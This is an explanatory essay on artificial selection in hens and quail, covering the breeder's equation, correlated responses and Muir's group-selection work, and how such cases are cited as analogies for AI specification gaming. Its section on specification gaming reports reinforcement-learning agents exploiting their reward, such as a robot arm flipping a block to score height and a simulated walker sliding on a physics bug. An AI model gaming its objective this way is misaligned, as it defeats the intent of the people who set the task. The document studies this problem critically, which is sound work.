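# Artificial selection experiments that produced unintended traits, and their use as illustrations of misdirected optimization

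## Artificial selection, selection criteria and specification gaming

In artificial selection, people choose which organisms, or which groups of organisms, reproduce. They usually choose by measuring something, such as the number of eggs each hen lays in a year, and this measure is the selection criterion. The criterion may capture only part of the intended goal, which might be a flock that lays well on an ordinary farm. Writers on artificial intelligence cite a handful of breeding cases to support the general claim that selecting on a measured criterion produces whatever raises the measurement, whether or not people want it.

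Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, brought breeding cases into this literature with two essays published in November 2007. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes beetles that ate each other's young after an experimenter selected for small populations, and *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* describes hens that pecked each other to death after breeders selected for egg yield. Both essays discuss AI only briefly. The beetle essay ends by recommending evolutionary biology as practice for thinking about "other weird mindish processes that do not work like you do". In the hen essay, Yudkowsky warns that a breeder who selects for ten or twenty generations gets a small, weak evolution shaped by the exact set-up, far from the process that made butterflies, and that the same caution applies to evolution simulated on computers.

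An unsigned reader's comment under *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* is the bluntest version of the general claim. The reader wrote that artificial evolution delivers exactly what the fitness function (the formula that scores the candidates) rewards, even when the person who wrote the function has not understood what that is. Another reader replied that the breeders did not get even that much, because they scored individual hens on eggs and got fewer eggs than they could have by scoring whole groups. This is a fair correction, since selecting on a score does not guarantee the largest possible rise in that score and sometimes hardly changes it. Breeders have equations to predict how far a score will rise and what else will change with it.

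### One round of selection

In the simplest scheme the breeder measures every animal in the flock, ranks them by score, keeps the best share as parents and lets only those mate. When the offspring grow up, the breeder measures them as well. The difference between their average and the previous generation's average is the response to selection. The breeder's equation predicts it:

R = h²S

In the equation R = h²S, R is the response, and S, the selection differential, is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the whole flock. Heritability, h², is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in a trait that comes from gene effects parents pass on to their offspring. The equation follows from a plot of each offspring's score against its parents' average score. If the points lie along a straight line, the slope is the heritability, so parents who average S above the flock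 have offspring who average h² times S above it. Walsh and Lynch, in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, find elements of the equation in work by Karl Pearson from 1903 and credit Jay Lush with popularizing it in 1937.

Suppose a flock averages 250 eggs a year, the chosen parents average 280, and the heritability of egg number is 0.3. Then S is 30, R is 0.3 × 30 = 9, and the next generation should average 259.

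The other 21 eggs are not inherited because a hen's score only partly reflects what she passes on. Some of the best layers had good luck with feed, health or position in the barn. Others had a lucky combination of genes that breaks up when sperm and egg cells form.

A heritability of 0.3 is rather high for egg number. Ni, Calus and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic parameters, reciprocal cross differences, and age-related heterosis of egg-laying performance*, estimated it at about 0.15 in Beijing-You chickens, White Leghorns and their crosses, which would cut the gain in the example to 4.5 eggs. Kour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Delineating maternal influence in regulation of variance in major economic traits*, studied an Indian flock of White Leghorns with almost the same average as the imaginary one, 251.7 eggs by 64 weeks of age. They estimated the heritability of that count at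 0.05, with an equally large uncertainty. Breeders had developed the line by selecting on this same count, and Kour and colleagues suggest that the selection may have helped lower its heritability. Because cockerels don't lay eggs, a breeder has to judge them by the records of their daughters or sisters. A breeder who picks cockerels at random gets half the response.

Breeders compare selection across flocks by dividing S by the trait's standard deviation, σ, to get the selection intensity, i. For a normally distributed trait, keeping the top 5% gives an intensity of 2.06, and keeping the top quarter gives 1.27. In the Indian flock the standard deviation was 25.6 eggs, so parents 30 eggs above average would mean an intensity of about 1.17, slightly weaker than keeping the top quarter.

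The equation predicts well for one or a few generations. Over longer periods, as Walsh and Lynch explain, selection changes how common the relevant genes are, heritability shifts, and prediction gets much harder. Animals with extreme scores may also be less fertile, in which case natural selection counteracts the breeder's selection.

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, does not include why a hen laid 280 eggs. She may have an efficient metabolism, or she may have kept other hens from the feeder. If the trait responsible is heritable, selecting for egg number increases it in the next generation.

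### Traits that change along with the selected one

A correlated response is a change in a trait that nobody selected, because it shares genes with a trait that somebody did. Walsh (2021), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives its size for selection on a trait x and a change in another trait y:

CR = i · h_x · h_y · r_A · σ_Py

CR is the change in the average of y in one generation, and i is the intensity of selection on x. h_x and h_y are the square roots of the heritabilities of x and y. The genetic correlation, r_A, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the heritable parts of x and y vary together. σ_Py is the standard deviation of y measured across the flock, which gives CR the units of y.

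Kour and colleagues supply real numbers for an example. Let x be the number of eggs a hen lays by 40 weeks of age, with a heritability of 0.19, and let y be the weight of her eggs at that age, with a heritability of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 3.34 grams. The genetic correlation between the two is −0.38. With an intensity of 1, the formula gives

1 × √0.19 × √0.38 × (−0.38) × 3.34 ≈ −0.34 grams.

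Each generation of selection would add about 3.5 eggs to a starting average of 118 and make the eggs about a third of a gram lighter, from a starting average of 51.3 grams. These figures are rough because the underlying estimates have wide margins of error (the correlation is −0.38 ± 0.17). Poultry breeders would still expect the direction, because a hen that lays more eggs has fewer resources to put into each one.

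Observing the animals is not enough to predict how selecting for one trait will change another. Walsh describes two traits that are correlated in the living animals, so that choosing parents high in one also yields parents high in the other. Their offspring may still be higher, lower or unchanged in the second trait. A correlation caused by shared living conditions disappears in the next generation. Only the genetic correlation carries over, and estimating it requires records on many relatives.

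The formula also covers a case that matters more for the AI argument, in which the breeder measures x but wants to improve y. Any improvement in y is then a correlated response. If r_A is high, y improves nearly as much as it would under direct selection. If r_A is zero, x improves every generation while y stays the same, and if r_A is negative, y gets worse as x improves.

Correlated responses are normal because most genes that affect one trait also affect others, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Breeders knew the pattern long before anyone could read DNA, and the review *The dark genome and pleiotropy* (2019) notes that selection on one trait commonly changes others in plant and animal breeding. In *Effect direction meta-analysis of GWAS identifies extreme, prevalent and shared pleiotropy*, Xiang, van den Berg and colleagues (2020) measured pleiotropy in more than 44,000 dairy cattle.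 They first adjusted 34 traits statistically to make them almost uncorrelated, so that they would not count one trait several times under different names. The DNA variants that passed their significance test still affected ten of the 34 traits on average, and some affected 22.

Watanabe, Stringer and colleagues found in *A global overview of pleiotropy and genetic architecture in complex traits* (2019) that 90% of the stretches of human DNA associated with any of 558 traits overlapped with stretches associated with others. This is weaker evidence of pleiotropy than the figure suggests, because one stretch can contain different variants that affect different traits. Neighbouring variants also produce a genetic correlation between traits, since offspring tend to inherit them together, but the correlation fades over the generations as recombination separates them. *Large-Scale Analyses of GWAS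 Identify Five Key Pleiotropic Genes* (2026) contrasts early studies, which suggested that pleiotropy might be universal, with recent work in which a given gene region affects only a limited set of related traits. If the narrower view is right, a breeder should still expect selection for one trait to change others, but mostly closely related ones.

According to Groen Kennisnet's *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024), unwanted correlated responses are hard to predict, and breeders usually notice them only afterwards because it takes time to see that a run of bad cases is more than coincidence.

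### Specification gaming

In machine learning, specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The definition used here comes from *Specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in April 2020. They had collected around 60 examples. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, researchers also call this behaviour reward hacking.

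In one example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, reasonably assuming that it would be high only if the block sat on top of something. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward, and was much easier than picking the block up and placing it.

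Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked as it should. In their view, a better algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find an intricate way to score that a poorer one would miss. They add that a surprising solution is not necessarily a failure. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised experts and proved pivotal. That move and the flipped block both came from a search for whatever scores well. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones, so a person has to compare the result with the goal.

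The definition of specification gaming does not require intent, although the word "gaming" suggests it. Neither the robot arm nor the hens knew that people wanted a stack of blocks or were counting eggs.

### Gaming, side effect or mismatch

Breeding cases cited as examples of a gamed selection criterion are often something else, so each case needs to be classified before it can support an argument. The classes have a precedent in AI research in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning programs and treats reward gaming, side effects and distributional shift as separate problems.

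In specification gaming, a trait that doesn't serve the goal is itself the reason for a high score. The flipped block is one example. Another would be a plant that scored well in a weight-based yield test by holding more water, when the farmer wanted grain.

A side effect is an unmeasured change that occurs even though the goal is achieved. Dairy breeders, for example, wanted more milk and got it, but the genes that raise milk yield also tend to raise the risk of udder infection. *Distinguishing pleiotropy from linked QTL between milk production traits and mastitis resistance* (2020) cites estimates of between 0.21 and 0.55 for the genetic correlation between the two. The infection itself does not increase the recorded milk yield.

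A mismatch between test and use arises when a criterion works under the conditions of selection but fails under the conditions of use. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift. Breeders face it when a research station develops a crop that poor farmers then grow on worse land. Walsh treats yield at the station and yield on the farm as two correlated traits, so the correlated-response formula applies unchanged. If heritability and selection intensity are the same in both places and the genetic correlation is 0.4, then even if the station measures yield accurately, selecting there gives farmers only 40% of the gain they would get from selection on their own fields.

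A case can belong to more than one class, depending on what the selector wanted. The White Leghorns gained 3.5 eggs and lost a third of a gram per egg in each generation. The lighter eggs are a side effect for a farmer who sells by number, and also for one who sells by weight, since the total weight still rises by about 2% a generation. But if the buyer refuses eggs under 50 grams, the same trend could hurt the farmer. If nothing slowed it, the average egg would weigh about 48 grams after ten generations, and the number of eggs the farmer could sell would fall by nearly half even as the total number laid kept rising. The case would then look much like gaming, although the genes and the selection criterion are the same.

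The boundaries are also blurry in machine learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) lists overlooked side effects among the dangers of optimizing a proxy for the true reward. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so their examples of gaming include a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which an error in the simulator's physics made possible. One could equally call this a mismatch, because the same score might have measured walking well enough in a world with real friction.

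## Hens bred for egg yield

According to Yudkowsky's essay *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (19 November 2007), animal breeders before 1995 mated the hens that laid the most eggs and expected yields to keep rising. But some of those hens had outproduced their neighbours by pecking them, so the programmes raised egg production but also produced birds that farmers had to cage individually or keep with clipped beaks. Researchers then bred from the best groups of hens instead of the best individuals, and average survival more than doubled in six generations.

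Yudkowsky took the example from GreyThumb.blog. Its author, Adam Ierymenko, saw a parallel between a 1995 abstract by William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, and D. L. Liggett, and Enron, the energy-trading company that collapsed in 2001. Enron rated its employees every year, fired the bottom 10% and gave the top performers large raises and bonuses. Its traders sat close together on crowded floors and had many ways to improve their figures, including cheating and probably exploiting one another. The blog concluded that Enron's managers ended up with aggressive employees and that productivity fell.

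One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that bad incentives explain Enron without any evolutionary theory. Another replied that Enron's ranking was a selection criterion and that the traders supplied the variation by changing how they worked. The first reader has the stronger argument. Nobody at Enron inherited anything from a successful trader, and the staff knew how the company scored them and could adjust within weeks. In a breeding line, change has to come through genes, so the result depends heavily on which birds the breeder chose and where they lived when the breeder measured their egg yield.

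The essay is misleading on that point. Its figures come from Muir's work and nearly match those he published in 1996. But the experiment that produced them started with hens that were already killing each other, and Muir bred the killing out. He did not make a peaceful flock violent by selecting the best individual layers.

### Muir's experiment

American egg farms in the early 1980s kept hens in "colony" or "battery" cages, several birds to a cage, and trimmed their beaks to limit injuries. In Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), Muir told the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson that nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid a given egg. The breeding companies therefore moved their test birds into single cages. Muir suspected that this was a mistake, partly because his doctoral work with flour beetles had led him to expect competition to distort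 selection. Few colleagues agreed, and his former supervisor told him he was risking his tenure on the experiment.

Muir's solution was to score the whole cage instead of each hen. He began in 1982 with a synthetic line of White Leghorns, made by crossing several strains. He caged hens by sire family, so all the birds in a cage had the same father, with nine to a cage at first and twelve later. After the first generation he left their beaks intact. He recorded survival and egg production for each family, then kept or rejected the family as a whole. He also maintained an unselected control line, which had about as many breeding birds as the selected line and was housed in one-bird cages.

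A cage's egg total reflects any harm the hens do to one another. A hen that lays 20 extra eggs by driving a cage mate off the feeder adds nothing to the total if the cage mate lays 20 fewer. Housing relatives together makes selection by cage total more effective because relatives tend to share the genes that make them aggressive or tolerant. An aggressive family therefore lowers its own score, whereas in a cage of unrelated hens the victims would mostly carry other genes. Geneticists call the effect of one bird's genes on another's performance an indirect genetic effect. Its mathematics is better discussed with Muir's later work on quail.

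Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported these changes in the selected line:

| Selected hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Rate of lay (eggs per hen per day) | 52% | 68% |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

"Eggs per hen housed" divides the number of eggs by the number of hens originally placed in the cage, so a hen that dies in her third month lowers the average for the rest of the year. This measure rose 2.6-fold, mostly because hens lived about 2.1 times as long. Their rate of lay rose only 1.3-fold, and their eggs did not get heavier. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the rate of lay kept rising by about 4% a generation. By generation 6, selected hens in shared cages died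 no more often than control hens that lived alone (8.8% against 9.1%).

The speed of the response to selection surprised even Muir. In the first few generations, the response exceeded the selection differential, which under the breeder's equation would require a heritability above 1, an impossible value. Muir told Wilson that when he mentioned this at a European university, the audience concluded that he did not know what he was talking about. He explains that the ordinary equation counts only the effect of a hen's genes on her own laying, whereas group selection also changes her effect on every other hen in the cage, and these effects add up across eleven cage mates.

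Part of the apparent response to selection may have come from changes in the shared cages that had nothing to do with breeding, such as better ventilation or gentler handling. The control hens lived alone, so comparisons with them couldn't rule this out. Muir needed unselected hens in the same shared cages, which he didn't have until the seventh generation.

Published accounts also differ on the starting mortality. The 1996 abstract gives 68% in generation 2, while a 1998 review by Muir and his collaborator J. V. Craig gives 30.6%. The lower figure does not fit the rest of the 1996 data. If 30.6% of the hens had died in a 365-day year, average survival would have been at least 253 days (0.694 × 365), but the reported average is 169. A mortality of 68% fits if the hens that died lasted about 77 days on average. The 30.6% may describe a shorter period or another generation.

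### Three stocks in two kinds of cage

After seven generations, Muir and Craig compared the selected line with the control line it came from and with a commercial strain. They housed hens with intact beaks either alone or in groups of twelve from the same stock. By 58 weeks of age, 89% of commercial hens in the twelve-bird cages had died, compared with 54% of control hens and 20% of selected hens.

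More than half of the unselected control hens died, compared with 20% of their selected relatives in the same kind of cage, so Muir's selection had a large effect even if other things in the building had changed. The exact size of that effect is less certain. The selected line's 20% mortality was more than twice the 8.8% reported for a full year one generation earlier, so conditions in the two trials presumably differed.

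The ranking of the three strains was very different in single cages. The commercial strain, whose hens were the most likely to die in shared cages, laid the most eggs. No hen died of cannibalism, since each was housed alone.

In a companion paper on behaviour, Craig and Muir (1996) reported that young adult hens of the three stocks behaved alike when caged singly. In the twelve-bird cages, the stocks differed in six of the twelve kinds of behaviour recorded, with the commercial hens standing apart from the other two. A separate count of fights, threats and similar acts was highest in the commercial strain, lower in the control line and lowest in the selected line. Muir's selection had not made the birds meeker in general, though. In staged contests between pairs of birds, selected hens were no more submissive than control hens, and selected males were more aggressive than control males and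 tended to dominate them. Muir had selected for how families of hens got on in a shared cage, and the calmer behaviour appeared in that setting.

Breeders tested the commercial strain's ancestors in single cages. A hen alone in a cage cannot steal food from a rival, and she would gain nothing by pecking one even if she could reach it. Whatever made the commercial hens violent, aggression did not help their ancestors get chosen for breeding, at least while breeders tested them alone. This makes it hard to accept the usual popular account, which attributes the strain's 89% mortality to selection on individual egg counts. The breeders selected for hens that lay well in single cages and got them, but farmers then kept those hens in groups. In the terms set out earlier, this is a mismatch between test and use. Muir described it to Wilson in much the same way, saying that the environment of selection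 was different from the environment of production.

The company that supplied Muir's commercial birds was outraged when he first presented the results, because he had kept its hens in full light with untrimmed beaks. The complaint has some force. Farmers trimmed beaks precisely to prevent these deaths, and Muir concedes that trimming largely solved the problem in practice, though he objected to it because it cost money and hurt the birds. The 89% death rate therefore shows how the strain would fare without the precautions that farms normally took.

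### Why the commercial hens were violent

If single-cage testing did not reward aggression, the commercial strain's aggression must have another explanation. Genes that promote early or heavy laying may also promote aggression, which would make aggression a correlated response to selection for yield. Chance can also make a trait more common in a small breeding population. Single cages and trimmed beaks shielded aggressive families from the consequences of their behaviour, so selection did not remove them. The strain's founders may also have been aggressive. Comparing three stocks at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations or establish that the commercial strain had become more aggressive over time.

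Evidence on that last point conflicts. According to the US Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Research Service, deaths from aggression and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold in one commercial line during more than 20 years of selection, while its egg production rose significantly.

Anderson, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Genetic Selection on Behavioral Profiles of Single Comb White Leghorn*, found no evidence that decades of selection for egg production had made hens more aggressive. They compared three strains that Canadian researchers had founded in 1950, 1959 and 1972 and bred at random ever since with a commercial strain from the 1990s that shared ancestors with all three. The team observed 192 hens, housed six to a cage, from 22 to 90 weeks of age. Aggression, feather pecking, fearfulness and average feather cover were similar across the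 strains, which Anderson and colleagues say contradicts what Muir and Craig had suggested.

The test had little statistical power because each strain had only two groups of 24 hens and aggression was extremely rare. At the commercial strain's rate of 0.0005 acts per bird per minute, an observer would wait about five and a half hours to see one aggressive act in a cage of six. The 1950 strain's rate was twice as high, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, hens that fight this rarely are very different from a flock that loses 89% of its members, and the result makes it unsafe to assume that Muir's commercial strain was typical of the industry.

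There is also evidence that testing hens alone can work well. *Estimation of genetic parameters based on individual and group mean records* (2004) used three generations of records from two commercial White Leghorn lines kept in both single and group cages, with more than 17,000 individual records and about 2,500 group averages. It found that cockerels ranked almost identically on individual and group records, and concluded that selection in single cages should improve laying in groups. This is compatible with Muir's result, because if the hens of a line rarely injure each other, testing them in shared cages reveals little that single cages would miss. The mismatch between single-cage and group performance therefore depends on the line, and a breeder has to measure it to know whether it exists.

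### Hens selected while they competed

Yudkowsky's mechanism instead requires hens to live together while the breeder scores them individually. This is possible in floor pens with trap nests, which close behind a hen so that a worker can record which hen laid the egg. A hen that keeps others from the feeder could then raise her own egg count and be chosen as a parent because of it.

This fits some older experiments, in which Lowry and Abplanalp (1970, 1972) and Craig and colleagues (1975) found that hens from lines selected for egg production under competition tended to be socially dominant. In the 1972 study, Lowry and Abplanalp compared White Leghorns from a line bred for high egg number and slightly larger eggs with hens from a control line that had split from it in 1958 and then gone through ten generations without selection. When they put four hungry hens from each line in a pen together,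 the selected hens were better at taking and keeping a place at the food.

Dominance probably helps a hen most at the beginning of her laying life. James and Foenander (1961), in *Social behaviour studies on domestic animals. I. Hens in laying cages*, determined the social rank of neighbouring caged hens by staging encounters between pairs. Low-ranking hens started laying later, but rank did not appear to affect how fast they laid after that. The effect seemed to arise only when the birds were first housed. If that holds generally, selecting hens on a full year's egg count favours dominance slightly, and selecting on only the first few months favours it more. Breeders have often used part-year records because they shorten the wait between generations, and the lines that Craig and colleagues studied in 1975 had been bred for early egg production.

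These lines are the closest example of specification gaming in hens, but the fit is loose. The selected hens in the 1972 study matured 12 days earlier than the controls, laid 18 more eggs by 1 January and laid heavier eggs. They were no larger in body, so size does not explain why they won contests at the feeder. The breeders got the extra eggs they wanted, along with some added social dominance that may have helped individual hens to be selected as parents. Part of the gain in a hen's score might have come from disadvantaging her neighbours, but the line as a whole improved. This older work shows nothing like a collapse in a flock's output caused by selecting the best layers.

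A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay writes that breeders of cattle, apples and wheat typically ignore the effects that individuals have on each other, yet yields still rise reliably every year. The commenter also describes the chicken experiment as designed to produce the bad outcome, but Muir's purpose was the opposite.

It is also unclear whether the dominant hen does most of the damage. Neil O'Sullivan, research director of the breeding company Hy-Line International, told the poultry trade publication WATTAgNet that a bully at the feeder causes long-term stress in the hens below her, and that these submissive birds often end up attacking her. They tend to attack during or just after laying, when the lining of her vent is exposed. Ian Duncan, a poultry behaviour specialist at the University of Guelph, gave a different explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens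 For the '90s* (1994). He said the pecking has less to do with aggression than with "a feeding mechanism gone wrong", in which caged hens mistake their companions for food. If either is right, the hens that kill are not simply those that win at the feeder, and a high egg count would be a poor guide to which birds carry the dangerous trait.

### How the story changed

The same newspaper article gives an early, accurate popular account of Muir's work. Muir housed families of half-sisters together, measured each family's eggs and deaths, and bred only from the best families. He also put 12 commercial hens and 12 of his own in cages without trimming their beaks. After about 30 weeks, 40% of the commercial birds and 4% of his had died. The article does not mention a line that Muir bred by selecting the best individual hens.

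The story included such a line by January 2007, ten months before Yudkowsky's essay. A blog post titled *Nobody here but us chickens* (2007) reports a talk in which Wilson, a leading advocate of group selection in evolutionary biology, described two experiments. In one, researchers picked the best layer from each cage and put these hens together. In the other, they picked the best cages. Within a few generations, the first procedure produced antisocial birds that fought. "You pick the best," Wilson joked, "and in six generations you get sociopaths." One commenter asked how many eggs each hen and each cage had laid under the two procedures. The blogger replied that the data were not Wilson's and listed Muir's papers, but nobody in the discussion gave egg counts for the first procedure.

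Wilson told the story at greater length in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. In this version, choosing the best hen in each cage makes egg production fall, and choosing the best cages makes it rise by 160% in six generations. The 160% figure is correct, since production rose from 91 eggs to 237, although most of the rise came from more hens surviving. Wilson also uses the supposed pair of treatments to answer an objection. Some biologists attribute Muir's result to kin selection, in which a gene spreads by benefiting relatives who carry it, because the hens in each cage were sisters. Wilson replies that they were sisters under both methods, so kinship cannot explain the difference. His reply works only if Muir actually used the first method. In the experiment Muir published in 1996, every selected cage held a family, so the design cannot show how well group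 selection would have worked on unrelated hens.

The 2016 interview contains both the story and the best reason to doubt it. In his introduction, Wilson says that hens were housed nine to a cage and that the most productive hen from each cage was used as a parent. He then shows a photograph of three battered survivors whose six companions were "murdered". A few paragraphs later, Muir explains that breeders couldn't measure individual performance in group cages because they couldn't tell which hen had laid which egg. Without trap nests or something similar, nobody could have identified the most productive hen. But Muir didn't correct Wilson, and said that he had expected the results.

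Margaret Heffernan, a businesswoman and author, brought the hens to a much larger audience in her TED talk *Forget the Pecking Order at Work* (Heffernan, 2015). In her account, the peaceful birds are just an average flock that Muir "let alone for six generations", and the violent ones are "superchickens", the most productive individuals, from which he kept selecting the best. At the end, the average flock is plump, fully feathered and laying far more eggs, and all but three of the superchickens are dead. Heffernan concludes that companies should stop recruiting stars and setting them against each other.

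This version leaves out the selection that produced the improvement. An unselected average flock has a selection differential of zero, so the breeder's equation predicts no improvement. Muir's control line was such a flock, and its hens did badly when he put them in twelve-bird cages. The birds that flourished came from selecting the best families in each of seven generations. Muir makes a similar complaint in Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order*, where he says that Heffernan called the wrong hens super and that the super birds are the breed "where everyone gets along". He otherwise thinks the comparison with workplaces holds, within limits, and he was pleased by the attention. In the magazine's own summary, he fills one cage with nine average hens and another with nine star layers, which is a further departure from the experiment.

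Details continued to change in retellings. ASIS International's *Pecking Order* (2016), citing Heffernan's talk, dates the study to 2005 and reports a 68 percent increase in the average group's egg laying. In Muir's paper, 68 percent is the rate of lay that the selected hens reached in generation 6, up from 52 percent.

### The claim of a direct comparison

Muir wrote something similar himself, so the retellers are not solely to blame. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) write that the hen work directly compared individual with group selection, "starting with the same base population". They report that group selection greatly improved survival, while individual selection failed and made it worse. The individually selected birds laid less, pecked feathers extensively and died more often.

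They cite the 1996 papers for this, but the abstracts of those papers do not describe such a line. Muir's abstract describes a selected line and an unselected control. The abstract on behaviour adds the commercial strain, but describes only the selected line as derived from the control. The 1998 review by Muir and Craig also has a selected line, a control and a commercial line.

The "individually selected" birds of 2013 are most likely the commercial strain. Breeders had selected those birds largely on individual records, and the description of heavy feather pecking and high mortality matches how they fared in the twelve-bird cages. If so, the two strains did not share a base population in the way a controlled experiment requires, and nobody measured the commercial birds' survival before and after individual selection. The claim that individual selection "resulted in a deterioration" would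 then be an inference from one strain doing worse than another. An unpublished or little-known individually selected line may exist, but until someone produces its egg counts, the story of the best layer taken from each cage is best treated as a thought experiment about hens. Muir did later test the two kinds of selection side by side in quail.

### How breeders test hens now

Muir gave Wilson a partisan but informative account of how the industry responded. He said the company whose commercial birds he had used did not change its methods and did not prosper. Another company was already selecting whole sire families in group housing. It had copied the practice from maize breeders, who judge plants by the row because single plants vary too much, and was not particularly trying to reduce competition. Muir says he talked this company out of moving its birds to single cages, and he credits group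 selection for much of its later success.

He also describes roughly the reverse problem in pigs. A firm called Newsham Hybrids used group selection on pigs living with peaceful relatives, and the pigs' welfare improved quickly. New owners later got rid of the lines, complaining that the animals were "pacifists" that took a beating when farmers mixed them with ordinary, unrelated pigs.

Large layer breeders now combine both kinds of test. Hy-Line and the Institut de Sélection Animale told WATTAgNet that they place the daughters of each cockerel in groups of 5 to 12 on contractors' farms, so that all the hens in an enclosure share a father. They use many such groups on different farms, in conventional cages and larger furnished ones, because some families perform consistently across settings and others do not. Staff record eggs, deaths and temperament, including how the birds react when someone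 enters in overalls of an unfamiliar colour. O'Sullivan says that survival responds most to this kind of selection, followed by egg production, which matches the order in Muir's results.

The Institut de Sélection Animale goes further and keeps large groups of untrimmed birds under bright light, roughly the conditions that had annoyed Muir's supplier. If a family is overly aggressive, the company takes that into account when it chooses among the family's relatives. In another project, it keeps untrimmed pedigree hens in floor pens with trap nests to record each hen's egg count and behaviour in a group. Buyers can also consult independent trials. NC State Extension (2025) reports on nine commercial strains kept from 17 to 69 weeks of age, with results for caged and cage-free hens and post-mortem findings for the birds that died in each system.

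Breeding companies still house most of their pedigree birds individually, in clean buildings with filtered air, because they need egg records for each hen and certainty about parentage. They then use results from relatives housed in groups to adjust their selection among these birds. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* (2013) lists the traits in one such scheme by type of housing. Feed consumption is listed only for single cages and feathering only for group cages, while laying and mortality are listed for both and for practical farm conditions. For laying in the second recording period, the listed genetic gain is 0.389 in single cages, 0.215 in group cages and 0.174 in practical conditions, so the gain on farms is less than half the gain in single cages.

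## Quail bred for body weight in shared cages

Muir's hen experiments did not establish how strongly one bird's genes affect another's performance. He later estimated this in Japanese quail, which mature in about six weeks and readily attack and even eat each other. Unlike in the published hen work, he also selected two lines from the same stock side by side, one using a method that took account of cage mates and the other using one that ignored them.

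### Griffing's model

The theory dates from 1967. Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, treated an animal's trait as a sum of contributions from every member of its group:

Pᵢ = μ + Dᵢ + Σ Sⱼ + Eᵢ

Pᵢ is the trait of animal i, for instance its weight, and μ is the population average. Dᵢ is the direct genetic effect, which is what animal i's genes do to its own weight. Sⱼ is the indirect genetic effect of cage mate j on animal i, and the sum runs over all n − 1 cage mates. Eᵢ covers everything that animals don't inherit. (S stands for "social" here, not for the selection differential of the breeder's equation.)

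An animal's D contributes to its own weight, and its S contributes to the weight of each of its cage-mates. The total effect of its genes on the cage is therefore D + (n − 1)S, which geneticists call the total breeding value.

*Associative Effects*, a textbook chapter on the subject, gives an imaginary group of four unrelated animals with an average score of 20 and no environmental differences:

| Animal | Direct effect | Effect on each cage mate | Own score | Total breeding value |
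|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9 | −4 | 33 | −3 |
| 2 | +5 | −1 | 26 | +2 |
| 3 | −6 | +2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | −8 | +3 | 9 | +1 |

Animal 1 has the highest score, partly because it has the best genes for its own growth and partly because it is the only one without animal 1 as a cagemate. Mating the two top scorers produces offspring that average 19.5, slightly worse than before, while mating the two lowest scorers produces offspring that average 20.5. The best pair is 2 and 4, whose offspring average 21.5, but a breeder selecting for high individual scores would not choose animal 4.

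### When selecting the best lowers the average

The same reasoning gives a formula for a whole population. Suppose that cage mates are unrelated and that the breeder chooses the heaviest birds with selection intensity i. A bird's weight includes its own D, so the average D rises by iσ²_D/σ_P, where σ²_D is the variance of direct effects and σ_P is the standard deviation of weight. Its weight does not include its own S. The average S changes only as a correlated response, by iσ_DS/σ_P, where σ_DS is the covariance between a bird's direct effect and its indirect effect. Every bird in the next generation has one D of its own and receives n − 1 indirect effects, so the average weight changes by

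R = i[σ²_D + (n − 1)σ_DS]/σ_P

If fast-growing birds reduce their neighbours' growth, the covariance σ_DS is negative. The response to selection turns negative once σ_DS falls below −σ²_D/(n − 1), where n is the number of birds in the cage. The covariance must therefore exceed the direct variance in magnitude in a cage of two, but only a fifteenth of it in a cage of 16. Competition that hardly matters in a pair can thus wipe out the gain in a crowded cage.

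Griffing also considered selecting whole groups by their average. The expected response is then never negative, because the group's average includes both its members' effects on their own trait and their effects on each other's. But *Associative Effects* shows that if animals have no effect on one another, selecting among groups of n unrelated animals gives only 1/√n of the response to individual selection, or a quarter for groups of 16.

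The model had little influence at first, partly because breeders could not observe S directly and had no reliable way to estimate it. To solve this, Muir spread the members of each family over many cages. If birds tend to be light wherever they share a cage with members of one family, that family probably has a negative indirect effect. A statistical method called BLUP (best linear unbiased prediction) combines this evidence across the whole pedigree to estimate D and S for every bird.

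### What the quail estimates predict

For quail weight at 43 days, with 16 birds to a cage, Muir and colleagues put the direct variance at 24.60, the covariance at −1.2, the indirect variance at 1.04 and the residual variance at 124.5 (all in grams squared). The bracket in the formula is then

24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6

Competition cancels nearly three quarters of the gain. At a covariance of −1.64 it would cancel all of it, and if the covariance were more negative than that, choosing the heaviest birds would make the flock lighter.

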